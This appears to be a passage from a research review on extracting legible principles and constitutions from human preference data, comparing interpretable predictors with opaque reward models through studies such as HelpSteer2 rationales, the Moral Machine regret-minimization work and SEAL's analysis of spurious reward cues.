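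GCAI splits the PRISM statements into separate principles and groups them with a method designed to represent minority views. It then favours the groups whose principles are most alike, treating similarity as a rough sign of consensus. It doesn't test whether these principles predict anyone's choices.

### What readers thought of the two constitutions

Bell and colleagues generated a ten-principle constitution with GCAI and another with ICAI, then showed both to 51 people recruited online. The participants said which they preferred for themselves and which they preferred for governing AI in the United States. They also compared the two on moral grounding, coherence and whether a diverse community could accept them.

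| Question | Chose GCAI | Chose ICAI | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Governing AI | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Acceptable to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 |

The margins are large, but the annotators' notes may not be the reason for them. Participants gave 102 written explanations for their first two choices. Seventy mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, and all 70 favoured GCAI. Those themes in the GCAI constitution probably came from PRISM, since the HelpSteer2 notes rarely mention them. The ICAI list is almost entirely about clear, detailed and relevant answers. A fairer test of the notes would compare ICAI with only the half of the constitution that came from the notes.

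Another 50 people rated individual principles without seeing the full lists. The ICAI principles had slightly higher average ratings on all nine questions, but most differences were within the margin of error. Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution as a whole, so a set of principles can appeal to them more than the individual principles in it do.

They also trained a small language model on each constitution. The two models' scores differed by about 0.3 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on BBQ, a test of social bias. But on 100 prompts written to elicit harmful answers, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the GCAI model's responses and 37% of the ICAI model's. Here too, the safety principles from PRISM may explain the difference.

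Bell and colleagues don't report how accurately either constitution predicts held-out choices. Their survey isn't evidence on that question, because people can admire a principle that has little to do with how they choose. "Avoid providing false or harmful information" is a good rule, but it can't predict which of two harmless, accurate answers a person will choose.

### Why the note can't be an input

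Giving annotators' notes to a predictor along with the answers would leak the choice it is meant to predict, because annotators write the notes after choosing and usually state their choice. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found a statement such as "@Response 1 is better than @Response 2" in 92.4% of the HelpSteer2 notes. A predictor could reach about 92% accuracy just by finding that statement.

Deleting the sentence wouldn't hide the choice, because the rest of the "flurk" note calls one answer snarky and the other accommodating.

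A fair test uses the notes only in training. One predictor learns from preference pairs with notes, another learns from the same pairs without them, and both predict the preferred answer in new pairs from only the prompt and answers. The difference in their accuracy measures what the notes add. A predictor could also use an annotator's notes on earlier pairs to predict her next choice, because those notes can't reveal a choice she hasn't made yet.

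### Training with reasons and predicting without them

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues ran this kind of test with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They trained one version to write the annotator's explanation and then the verdict, and another to output only the verdict. On RewardBench, the first scored 88.1% and the second scored 90.0%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same dataset scored 91.5%, so the version with explanations has a recovered share of 92%.

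The explanations did raise accuracy from 80.0% to 82.2% on the Chat-Hard category, which compares good answers with better ones and most resembles the training data. But they lowered it from 90.9% to 84.9% on reasoning, which covers mathematics and code. This may be because annotators' brief notes on general questions are poor examples of how to check a proof.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the model can learn why an answer is better more effectively on its own than from human explanations. They also caution that a larger dataset or more structured notes could change the result. The training method may also have contributed to the result. It rewards the model for reproducing the annotator's wording, and a typical note has about 100 words but only one verdict, so most of the training signal concerns how annotators write.

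Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, use notes in a way that avoids copying the wording. GPT-5 first splits each HelpSteer3 note into separate points. A reasoning reward model then lists its own reasons before giving a verdict, and another language model checks which of them match the annotator's points. The training reward is

$$\text{reward} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k P_k\, m_k \times v$$

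where $n$ is the number of points the annotator made, $m_k$ is 1 if the model's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the model's first $k$ reasons that match. The verdict $v$ is 1 if it agrees with the human label and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the annotator made four points and the model's first and third reasons match. If the model's verdict is right, the reward is $(1 + 2/3)/4$, or 0.42. If the fourth and fifth reasons match instead, the reward is 0.16, so the model gets a higher reward by putting the annotator's reasons first. The reward for a wrong verdict is always zero.

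Wang, Liu and colleagues compared this with training that rewards only the verdict, using the same pairs and settings. The scores for their two models are averages of their results on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

| Model and test | Labels only | Labels and human reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, RewardBench | 90.0% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, RM-Bench and JudgeBench | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, RM-Bench and JudgeBench | 80.3% | 84.6% |

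The gains of six and four points are good evidence that human reasons can improve a strong predictor even when they aren't available at test time. Some of the category results are noisy, however. The larger model's accuracy on JudgeBench's code questions rose by 19 points, but judging from the percentages, there are only 42 such questions, so the model answered just eight more correctly.

The reasons may have helped by directing the model to checkable faults rather than by conveying personal taste. GPT-5 was told to keep points based on specific evidence and remove generic subjective statements, which could include much of what a note reveals about the annotator. The remaining points are mostly about faults the model can check, such as an answer that exceeds a word limit. Both models gained most on JudgeBench, which tests this kind of checking.

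During training, both versions also agreed with the human labels about equally often. The advantage of learning from reasons appeared on the benchmarks, and Wang, Liu and colleagues don't report accuracy on held-out HelpSteer3 choices. They also don't test machine-written points or notes shuffled between pairs, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from using the annotators' own reasons and how much comes from making the model give specific evidence.

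### Rationales added to a chatbot's training

Reasons can also help train a chatbot directly. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They add a second term to its loss:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma \log \pi(r \mid x, y_w \succ y_l)$$

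Here $\pi$ is the probability that the chatbot assigns to rationale $r$ when told that answer $y_w$ beat answer $y_l$, and $\gamma$ sets how much the rationale counts. The rationale is a training target, so the chatbot doesn't need one when it answers a user. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper on the Community Alignment dataset, cites this work as a reason to think that explanations of individual comparisons may be more useful for preference learning.

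Just and colleagues used rationales written by language models that knew which answer had won. On one dataset, DPO with rationales needed about 3,000 pairs to beat the original chatbot 60% of the time, while ordinary DPO needed about 9,000. With enough pairs, DPO with rationales also won more than 60% of direct comparisons with ordinary DPO.

GPT-4o judged these contests, and Just and colleagues don't report how well either version predicts held-out human choices. The results show that rationales can help a chatbot produce answers that GPT-4o rates higher, but not whether they help predict human approval.

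The rationales' content did matter. When Just and colleagues trained a chatbot on shuffled rationales that no longer matched their pairs, it won less than 1% of contests against the one trained on the originals. But the irrelevant text may have damaged the chatbot, so this gap may overstate how much relevant rationales help.

Their theoretical argument has the label problem too, because they assume that knowing either the rationale or the label leaves little uncertainty about the other. The rationale "The first answer won" satisfies that assumption perfectly without explaining why that answer won.

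### People may not know what moved them

Wang, Liu and colleagues describe a judge as right for the wrong reasons when its verdict matches the human label but its reasons don't match the annotator's. This assumes that the annotator's stated reasons are the real ones, which psychologists have questioned since the 1970s.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977. People chose among four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position. They attributed their choices to differences in quality that didn't exist.

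HelpSteer2 may contain a similar effect. Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that annotators favoured the answer they read last. Their analysis of the annotators' notes covers dozens of possible reasons, from correctness to humour, but not position.

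Wu tested annotators' explanations more directly. Fifty participants compared pairs of chatbot answers, then explained their choices on a separate page. On four trials each, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps.

In one case, a participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's name "the morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised the rejected answer's "specific and accurate information" and cited a detail that appeared only there.

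One reply to this objection is that the stockings were identical, so any reason based on quality had to be false. Chatbot answers usually differ, and an annotator who says that one contains an error may well be right about both the error and its influence on their choice.

Wu's swaps also test whether people notice a changed answer, which is different from testing the reasons they give for a real choice. Some participants who didn't report a swap still wrote explanations that fit their original choice. In all, 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation. People may also understand their own choices better on subjects they care about. Wu cites earlier studies in which people noticed 33–50% of swaps involving moral and political views, compared with 13% for faces.

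Annotators' notes often matched the features that Movva and colleagues found in the Community Alignment dataset, which is some evidence that the notes track real differences. But a match doesn't show that the stated reason caused the choice.

### How new choices bear on the dispute

In the stockings experiment, testing the stated reasons on new choices would expose the false ones. When the pairs are identical, "choose the pair on the right" can predict choices better than chance, but "choose the better-made pair" can't. A stated reason that predicts no better than chance on many new pairs is probably not a general account of how the person chooses. It could still be true of the original choice, though, and the predictions could also fail because the model turned the reason into the wrong principle or the executor misapplied it.

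Success is harder to interpret. Suppose an annotator says she values thoroughness but is really swayed by length. Her stated reason will predict her choices well despite being wrong, because longer answers are often more thorough. Researchers could check which one sways her by testing pairs in which the shorter answer is more thorough, or by padding an answer without adding content and seeing whether her choice changes.

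Another useful test would be to extract three constitutions from the same pairs: one from the annotator's own notes, one from the notes of another annotator who made the same choices, and one from a language model's guesses at her reasons. If the first best predicted her new choices, her notes would contain lasting information about her that the other sources lacked. Most HelpSteer2 pairs have several annotators, but this test would also require linking each person's notes across pairs.

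Even that result wouldn't prove that she had correctly identified what influenced her in the first place. Wu cites studies in which people who accepted a swapped choice kept the new preference in later decisions. An annotator who writes that she values a warm tone may start choosing warmer answers because she wrote it.

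## Using a neural network to find missing principles in moral judgements

An annotator can only write down reasons she knows about. Researchers can look for missing reasons by finding choices that the known principles get wrong and an opaque predictor gets right. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) did this with moral judgements in *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*. "Regret" here means an avoidable error, where a simple model mispredicts a choice that a better model can predict.

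### Fifteen million decisions about a driverless car

The data come from an online study, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Participants in more than 200 countries made roughly forty million decisions about whom a driverless car should kill when it can't avoid killing someone. Agrawal and colleagues used the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car must either stay in its lane and hit one group of pedestrians or swerve and hit another.

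Each group contains some mix of twenty types of character, such as a girl, a female doctor, a criminal or a dog. A dilemma also specifies which group is in the car's lane and whether the groups are crossing legally, illegally or without a signal. Every dilemma is already coded as forty-two numbers that describe these details.

The first interpretable model gives each side a value:

$$v_{\text{side}} = \sum_i u_i\, l_i + \sum_m \lambda_m f_m$$

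Here $l_i$ is the number of characters of type $i$ on that side and $u_i$ is the value of each one. Each $f_m$ is 1 if principle $m$ applies to the side and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda_m$ is the principle's weight. The model started with two principles, a penalty for making the car swerve and another for crossing illegally. The difference between the two sides' values sets the probability of sparing one side, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Agrawal and colleagues call this 22-weight model the Hybrid model because it combines the consequences of a choice with rules that hold regardless of them.

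They then repeated the following steps:

1. Fit the interpretable model to the judgements.
2. Fit a neural network to the same judgements. Theirs was small, with three hidden layers of 32 units.
3. List the dilemmas on which the two models' predictions differ most.
4. Read those dilemmas and name what they have in common.
5. Add that property to the interpretable model as a new principle and refit it.

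They stopped when the two models' scores were as close as they could get them.

### Why the network is a better guide than the labels

The more obvious method would be to list the dilemmas where the interpretable model's predictions differ most from people's choices. Suppose 70% of the population would spare the group on the left in one dilemma, but only four people judged it and, by chance, only one of them spared that group. The interpretable model predicts 65% and the network predicts 68%.

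The interpretable model's real error is 5 points, but its prediction differs from the labels by 40 points and from the network's prediction by 3. Chance alone would produce a gap of 40 points or more from the labels in about 8% of such dilemmas. Among 100,000 such dilemmas, more than 8,000 false leads would rank above a genuine error of 30 points. Chance affects the network's estimate of 68% less because the network learned it from many judgements of similar dilemmas.

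To state this generally, let $f$ be the true share of people who would spare a side, $g$ the interpretable model's prediction, $\hat f$ the network's, and $y$ the recorded share, which is $f$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}(y-g)^2 = \mathbb{E}(f-g)^2 + \sigma^2$$

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat f-g)^2 = \mathbb{E}(f-g)^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f-g)(\hat f-f)\big] + \mathbb{E}(\hat f-f)^2$$

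Agrawal and colleagues argue that the network becomes the better guide when the last two terms of the second line add up to less than $\sigma^2$. This should eventually happen with more data, which reduces the network's errors.

This condition isn't quite sufficient. If the network made exactly the same mistakes as the interpretable model, the left side of the second line would be zero and the condition would hold, but there would be no disagreements to learn from. The network also has to be right where the interpretable model is wrong. In practice, Agrawal and colleagues considered the network good enough once it predicted better than the interpretable model.

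Agrawal and colleagues' real examples suggest a different benefit. In the dilemma with the largest gap between the interpretable model and the labels, the car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. In the data, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill the humans, while the network predicted 16.8%. They found 44 similar dilemmas, and in each one between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants chose to kill the humans.

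They call the odd result noise, but 649 independent people would almost never produce it by chance if the true share were around 20%. Repeated submissions or a recording error seem more likely. They also listed only dilemmas with at least 100 judgements, which already removes most sampling noise. Comparing with the network seems to have helped mainly by screening out bad records.

That help mattered more in later rounds. In the first round, four of the five largest gaps with the labels were also large gaps with the network, so the labels would have worked nearly as well. By the fourth round, the network was within nine points of the interpretable model on all five of the largest gaps with the labels, so a researcher working from the labels would probably have investigated all five without finding anything useful.

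### The principles they added

The Hybrid model's predictions differed most from the network's in dilemmas where an illegally crossing human was in the car's path and a legally crossing animal was in the other lane. In one such dilemma, 30.1% of 2,541 people chose to kill the human. The network predicted 27.2%, and the Hybrid model predicted 69.9%.

The Hybrid model went wrong because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in value between a human and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a principle that favours the humans and applies only when humans are on one side and animals on the other. If they had raised the value of every human instead, the model would have overestimated how much one extra person matters when both groups are human.

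A second cluster of disagreements led to a principle favouring the young over the old. This principle and the first one were two of six contrasts that Awad and colleagues had built into the dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added the other four, based on the experiment's design rather than the residuals: more people against fewer, women against men, fit people against fat people, and high status against low status.

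In the second round, they separated pregnant women and doctors from other humans and divided age more finely. They also gave criminals their own principle, because the model had started to overestimate how often people would save a criminal instead of an animal. In the third and fourth rounds, they added combinations, such as a car heading for humans who are crossing illegally when the alternative is to hit animals.

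### How much of the gap closed

The table gives held-out accuracy and AUC. Agrawal and colleagues split the data by dilemma, so no test dilemma appeared in training.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The two penalties only | 63.0% | 0.631 |
| Values of the characters only | 71.9% | 0.779 |
| Hybrid | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| With the six contrasts | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| With finer contrasts | 76.4% | 0.825 |
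| With two-way combinations | 76.4% | 0.829 |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |

The final interpretable model matched the network's accuracy and closed 84% of the gap in AUC. But the gap was small to begin with, since the Hybrid model already had a recovered share of 96%, and four rounds of new principles added only 1.2 points of accuracy. Still, the Hybrid model was wrong by 40 points about some choices between humans and animals, and an average over all dilemmas can hide serious mistakes about a few of them.

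The network may have missed something too. Agrawal and colleagues also report an upper bound of 80.4%, from predicting the majority's choice in each dilemma. This is like the look-up table used to measure completeness, but they scored it on the same judgements they used to build it. It is always right about a dilemma that only one person judged, so 80.4% is probably too high. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) reports 77% for a network with about thirty times as many weights, trained on three million Moral Machine scenarios. The two studies may have selected different dilemmas, but a larger network doesn't seem to predict much better.

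Agrawal and colleagues also gave the network the six contrasts as extra inputs, which directly tests how much named principles add. The contrasts helped when the network had little training data and made no visible difference when it had a lot. With enough examples, the network could evidently learn the contrasts from the data, as one would expect, since they can be computed from the dilemma.

Naming the principles also worked better than an automatic search. Agrawal and colleagues started another model with all the two-way and three-way interactions between the original inputs and repeatedly removed those that didn't reliably contribute. The remaining 181 features gave 75.8% accuracy, while the Hybrid model with its six contrasts reached 76.0% using 28 features. "Humans against animals" depends on all twenty character types at once, so no three-way interaction can express it.

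The last rounds made the model much harder to read. Its published list of weights has 211 entries, compared with 22 for the Hybrid model, and many make little sense alone. For example, a dog has a weight of 0.333 and an old man 0.271. An auditor who read only those two entries would conclude that people prefer dogs to old men, but a separate principle favouring humans over animals adds 1.034 to the old man's side. Someone who wanted a short constitution might do better to stop after the first round, though this would lose 0.8 points.

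### Testing the principles on new participants

Agrawal and colleagues chose the principles after seeing where the model failed, and they don't mention holding out any dilemmas from that search, so the test scores could be slightly too high. With millions of judgements, this probably matters less for overall accuracy than for the subtler principles, which may fit quirks of the original data. They tested three of the subtler principles in experiments for which they preregistered their predictions and sample sizes and recruited 2,086 people online.

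The first experiment tested whether people are less willing to save a criminal than another human when the alternative is to save a dog. They were less willing in all 18 comparisons, saving criminals less often by 9 to 24 percentage points. However, the strength of this principle varied. When the car was heading for an illegally crossing criminal, 37% of Moral Machine participants saved the criminal, compared with 63% in the new experiment. A model with weights from the original data would predict the wrong majority for the new participants.

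The second experiment concerned children who cross illegally. In an additive model, adding a woman to both sides changes nothing. But in the Moral Machine data, 66% of people spared a girl who was crossing illegally rather than an old woman, and only 53% did when a woman was added to each side. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children for breaking the rule but not the adult with them.

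Three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant, as was one of the eight comparisons where no difference was predicted. But the results in the preprint's supplement are in the opposite direction from the prediction. When the car was heading for a girl who was crossing illegally, participants spared the young side 65% of the time if she was alone and 70% if an adult was with her. The column headings may be swapped, since the effect is described as confirmed in the text. If the headings are correct, the experiment contradicts the principle, and a significance test that ignores direction wouldn't have revealed this.

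The third experiment tested how people treat pedestrians when there is no crossing signal. Participants saved women and athletes in the car's path at a rate about halfway between the rates for legal and illegal crossing. They saved men and large people less often than that. All four predicted differences were significant, and the four comparisons predicted to show no difference showed no significant one.

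The experiments, run with new participants, support at least two of the three effects. They don't test whether the complete model predicts new participants' choices better than the Hybrid model. That test would require fitting both models to the original data, then comparing their accuracy on the new judgements without changing their weights.

### Language models that propose the revision

Reading the disagreements and naming what they share is the slowest part of the procedure. Agrawal and colleagues left automating this to future work in 2020, but language models can now do some of it. In the main example, which concerns consumer choices, participants judged which of two fictitious products was better after four experts had approved or rejected each one. Participants knew how reliable each expert was, from 90% for the best to 60% for the worst.

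Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, prompted the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to explain these choices. Its proposed explanation was that people count approvals and use the best expert's rating only to break ties. The researchers turned this rule into a formula and compared it with Centaur, a language model they had fine-tuned on ten million choices from psychology experiments. They used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter to a measure of poor fit, so lower is better. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

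A language model had written the first rule, but the researchers themselves then looked for what it missed by inspecting the choices that Centaur predicted much better than the rule did. In these choices, people had picked the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert had approved it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted mixture of counting approvals and trusting the best expert, which lowered the AIC to 71.7.

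Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, used a language model for that step as well. Their system gives Qwen3-32B the code of the current interpretable model, along with choices that Centaur predicts better than that model does, and asks for an improved model. They started from three simple strategies and ran the system ten times from each. After five rounds, the average AIC was 80.7 and the best was 71.7. Several of the resulting models gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, much like the mixture people had found earlier.

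The evidence is weaker than the paper's claim to predict behaviour "at noise ceiling". The ceiling is Centaur's score, and a better predictor may exist. The AIC was also calculated on the same participants whose choices were given to Qwen3, and the best score was picked from many runs. Other researchers had described similar mixtures of strategies in 2018, so Qwen3 may have reproduced the answer from its training data instead of inferring it from the choices.

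The system also filters out less noise than the original method. It selects a choice when Centaur's log-likelihood for that choice exceeds the interpretable model's by a threshold of 0.05. For example, if a participant presses the wrong button, and Centaur gave that choice a 25% probability and the interpretable model 20%, the difference is 0.22. The system then gives Qwen3 the slip to explain, although both models gave the other choice a higher probability.

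In *From Residuals to Reasons*, by Rezaei and Krishnan (2026), language models read the cases where a simple model's prediction is furthest from the recorded outcome, then write a formula to correct it. The method doesn't use an opaque predictive model as a guide. In one dataset on protein production, the language models proposed that two ingredients work better together, and the corrections raised the share of variance explained from 41% to 65%. Rezaei and Krishnan kept a test set untouched until the end, which Binz, Rmus and colleagues did not. But Agrawal and colleagues warn about studying a model's largest errors against raw outcomes, and this would be riskier with human choices than with laboratory measurements.

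### From coded attributes to open-ended text

The interpretable model and the network in the Moral Machine study received the same 42 facts about each dilemma, so the gap between their predictions must have come from how they combined those facts. Agrawal and colleagues could also check a suspicious case by filtering for similar ones. They write that interpretable models can match opaque ones "if given structured features".

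Chatbot answers have no such list. A reward model may predict a choice from a property that nobody has named, and the answers where its predictions differ from a constitution's may share several properties. Someone trying to name the missing principle could then pick the wrong property. For example, Community Alignment's annotators rejected some answers about sustainability for being off topic, but a reader might have thought they objected to sustainability itself.

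Building the list takes a lot of work. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, 2025) studied 1,618 real moral dilemmas with people's judgements and written reasons. To compare the values that people and language models appealed to, Russo first had to extract 3,783 value expressions from the reasons and sort them into 60 values. Language models can help with this work. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), language models compare items in pairs and explain their choices, and a statistical model turns the explanations into a list of features. This list predicts about as well as those from established methods and has fewer features.

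Even a good list of principles may not be enough. Peterson, Griffiths and a co-author use results from computational learning theory to argue that turning a predictive model into an equally accurate interpretable one is sometimes intractable. The Moral Machine model came close to its network's accuracy, but the network's advantage was only about a point.

Preference data would still be a natural place to try the method. When Clifford and colleagues rewrote weak principles, they showed the language model pairs on which a principle disagreed with the human label. Many of those labels come from a single person, so some of the principles' apparent errors reflect labelling mistakes or personal taste. A reward model could filter these out by passing on only the pairs where it confidently disagrees with the constitution. The reward model would need far more training data than the 65 pairs in the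 first ICAI experiments.

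## What a gap between the two predictors reveals

Each experiment in this table compares a more readable predictor with an opaque one. The figures are held-out or benchmark accuracies, except that those for the 32 autoencoder features are rough conversions from AUC, and the last row gives win rates for answers the predictors selected.

| Data | Legible predictor | Opaque comparator | Legible | Opaque | Same base model? | Same training pairs? |
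|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, original labels | GPT-4o with an extracted constitution | Tuned PairRM | 68.5% | 69.2% | No | Yes |
| AlpacaEval, original labels | GPT-4o with an extracted constitution | GPT-4o as default judge | 68.5% | 72.6% | Yes | No |
| AlpacaEval, flipped labels | GPT-4o with an extracted constitution | Tuned PairRM | 66.4% | 38.5% | No | Yes |
| Five chat and Reddit datasets | 32 autoencoder features | Llama-3.2-3B reward model | about 62% | about 70% | No | Yes |
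| SafeRLHF | SparseRM | DenseRM | 94.4% | 94.7% | Yes | Yes |
| Three general benchmarks | SVR | Skywork-Reward-V2 | 87.2% | 90.3% | No | No |
| PPE, Chinese portion | OpenRS | Scalar reward model | 73.5% | 76.4% | Yes | No |
| RewardBench | Llama-3.1-70B, reason then verdict | Llama-3.1-70B, verdict only | 88.1% | 90.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Moral Machine | Weighted sum of 28 features | Neural network | 76.0% | 76.8% | No base model, same inputs | Yes |
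| HH-RLHF, best of 16 answers | 14 features scored by Flan-T5-XL | Fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% | 58.8% | Yes | Yes |

Only the Moral Machine row measures how much accuracy a predictor of human choices loses when it must decide through reasons people can read and nothing else changes. Both models in that row received the same coded facts and learned from the same judgements, and the readable one was 0.8 points less accurate.

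Three other rows are equally well matched but measure something else. SparseRM did nearly as well with random directions as with meaningful ones, so its 0.3-point loss comes mostly from reducing a network's internal state to 256 numbers. Llama-3.1-70B's verdict doesn't have to follow from the reason it just wrote. The Flan-T5-XL row measures how well each predictor selects answers that Claude 2 prefers.

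Telling GPT-4o to follow five short principles lowers its score as a judge by four points on the original AlpacaEval labels. The gaps in the remaining rows reflect differences in legibility as well as in the base model, the training data or both.

The studies by Laguna and colleagues and Clifford and colleagues don't appear in the table because neither has a suitable opaque comparator.

### Missing, badly combined or misread principles

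A legible predictor can do worse than an opaque one because its list lacks a principle that matters. Researchers can test for this by looking for the missing principle in cases where the two predictors disagree, as Agrawal and colleagues did with moral judgements, and then checking whether adding it narrows the gap on new pairs.

A short list of reasons leaves out most of the ways in which two answers differ. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model give reasons for choosing each of two options, then condensed these reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions. They found a direction in a text embedding for each dimension. Together, these directions covered 14–17% of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for chatbot answers. For chatbot answers, 15 directions chosen only to cover as much variation as possible would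 have covered about 43%.

A principle could easily be missing, but this doesn't show that one is. Wojtowicz and colleagues drew the two answers independently from the whole collection, so much of the variation may come from differences between the questions. Those differences wouldn't matter to people choosing between two answers to the same question.

A list can include every relevant principle and still lack a rule for combining them. To test for this, researchers can keep each principle's votes fixed and change only how a program combines them. If a rule fitted to the labels beats a majority vote on new pairs, the majority vote was combining the votes poorly. In the study by Clifford and colleagues, boosted trees did about as well as a majority vote. But with the ordinary principles, the trees' accuracy fell from 68.8% in training to 61.3% on the test, so they may have needed more data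 to find a better rule.

The model reading the principles may also misapply them. To test this, researchers can keep the principles and the combining rule fixed and have people or a stronger model cast the votes. If accuracy rises, the original model was misapplying the principles. Go and colleagues did something similar when they enlarged the model that scored their features from 80 million to 3 billion parameters while keeping the amount of training data fixed, and the win rate rose steadily.

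This test has two complications. A stronger reader may vote partly on its own opinion of the answers, which would raise accuracy without showing that the principles are good. And if a principle is bad, reading it more faithfully may lower accuracy, as with the misleading rubrics of Kawabata and Sugawara. A simpler check is to have the same model vote twice. When Clifford and colleagues did this, a model's two decisions on whether a principle applied matched only 87.0% of the time. Averaging repeated votes should remove some of this inconsistency, and any resulting gain in accuracy would come from applying the same words better.

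### Unequal data, knowledge and noise

The opaque predictor may do better only because it had more training data or a base model with more relevant knowledge. Researchers can test this by giving both predictors the same base model and the same preference pairs, then repeating the comparison with several amounts of data. If the legible predictor wins with 100 pairs and loses with 10,000, neither result alone shows how much accuracy is lost by requiring legibility.

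Prior knowledge is harder to equalise because outsiders rarely know what a base model was trained on. Laguna and colleagues used embeddings from Llama 2 because that model came out before their dataset, UltraFeedback. When they tried the later Llama 3, its embeddings correlated strongly with the ten concepts from the start, and additional concept labels brought little or no improvement. They suspect that Llama 3 was trained on the dataset. But Llama 3 is also more capable, so it might represent concepts such as correctness better even without that training. Using pairs collected after a base model's training ended would avoid this uncertainty.

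The gap may also arise because one predictor fits the noise in the labels more than the other. A large network can memorise the odd choices of particular annotators. This shouldn't help on unrelated pairs, but it can raise test accuracy if a random split puts the same annotators and nearly identical prompts in both the training and test sets. A search through hundreds of candidate principles can also fit noise, and the legible predictor then does worse on new pairs than it did in training.

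Researchers can check for both problems by comparing each predictor's training and test accuracy, and by making sure no annotator or prompt appears in both the training and test sets. They can also ask new people to relabel some of the test pairs. If the opaque predictor's lead disappears with the new labels, the lead probably came from predicting quirks of the original annotators.

*VISTA* (2026), a study of inferring people's tastes from a few answers, includes an artificial dataset that shows how much noise can limit accuracy. Simulated users choose between answers to questions such as "What should I eat tonight?", based partly on how much they like spicy or vegetarian food and partly on chance. Even a predictor that knows each user's exact tastes can reach only 66% accuracy. A legible predictor that scored 66% on this data would therefore have no room to improve. If an opaque one scored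 75% on its training pairs, it would have memorised some chance outcomes.

### Cues that nobody would endorse

An opaque predictor can also be more accurate because it uses a cue that no developer would write down as a reason. Suppose the two answers are equally good in 40% of pairs, and annotators choose the longer one in 60% of those. A predictor that uses length gets 60% of these pairs right, while one that ignores it gets 50%, so using length adds four points to overall accuracy.

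Those four points would also show up on new pairs from the same annotators, so the prediction is better. But a developer who used these predictions to train a chatbot would teach it to pad its answers. A constitution that leaves out "select the longer response" loses the four points but serves this developer better. Gaebler and colleagues' written criteria had a similar advantage because they reproduced less of the gender bias in the labels.

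A predictor's accuracy doesn't show which of its cues deserve endorsement. Length, for example, may be a reasonable cue, since some people may want longer answers and a longer answer often contains more useful information. The developer has to judge which cues to endorse, and can do so only after finding out which ones the predictor uses.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measured this for reward models trained on HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 Turbo record whether each conversation in 160,800 pairs showed each of 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the target features, which the developers of the dataset wanted a model to learn. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a model might learn by accident. Revel and colleagues then fitted a regression to the rewards:

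$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

Here $r(t)$ is the reward for conversation $t$ in pair $i$, and $t(\tau)$ is 1 if the conversation has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The constant $\alpha_i$ accounts for whatever the two conversations in a pair share, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, called the feature imprint, is the number of points the feature adds to the reward when the other features stay the same.

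They applied the regression to two versions of a public reward model from OpenAssistant. The earlier version was trained on three datasets, and the later one on those three plus HH-RLHF. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier version to 2.09 in the later one, whose rewards ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on the human choices in HH-RLHF therefore led the model to reward harmlessness, as intended, and reduced its unintended reward for eloquence, though that reward was still substantial.

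The later version ranked 74% of pairs as people had, and the earlier one 57%. The later version had trained on this dataset but still misranked 26% of it, including 8% that the earlier version had ranked correctly. Some of these errors may come from ambiguous pairs or doubtful labels. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of pairs. Among the rest, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both versions ranked correctly, but only 34% of those that both misranked.

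Imprints are correlations, so Revel and colleagues also tested the effect of changing an answer's style. They had another language model, Mistral 7B, rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone while preserving the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the reward model would newly misrank a pair rose by 13% when the preferred answer became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected answer became more positive.

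The three-point drop is less certain than these odds might suggest. One per cent of the dataset is about 1,600 pairs, which gives a standard error of 1.1 points. The rewriting may also have changed some content as well as tone.

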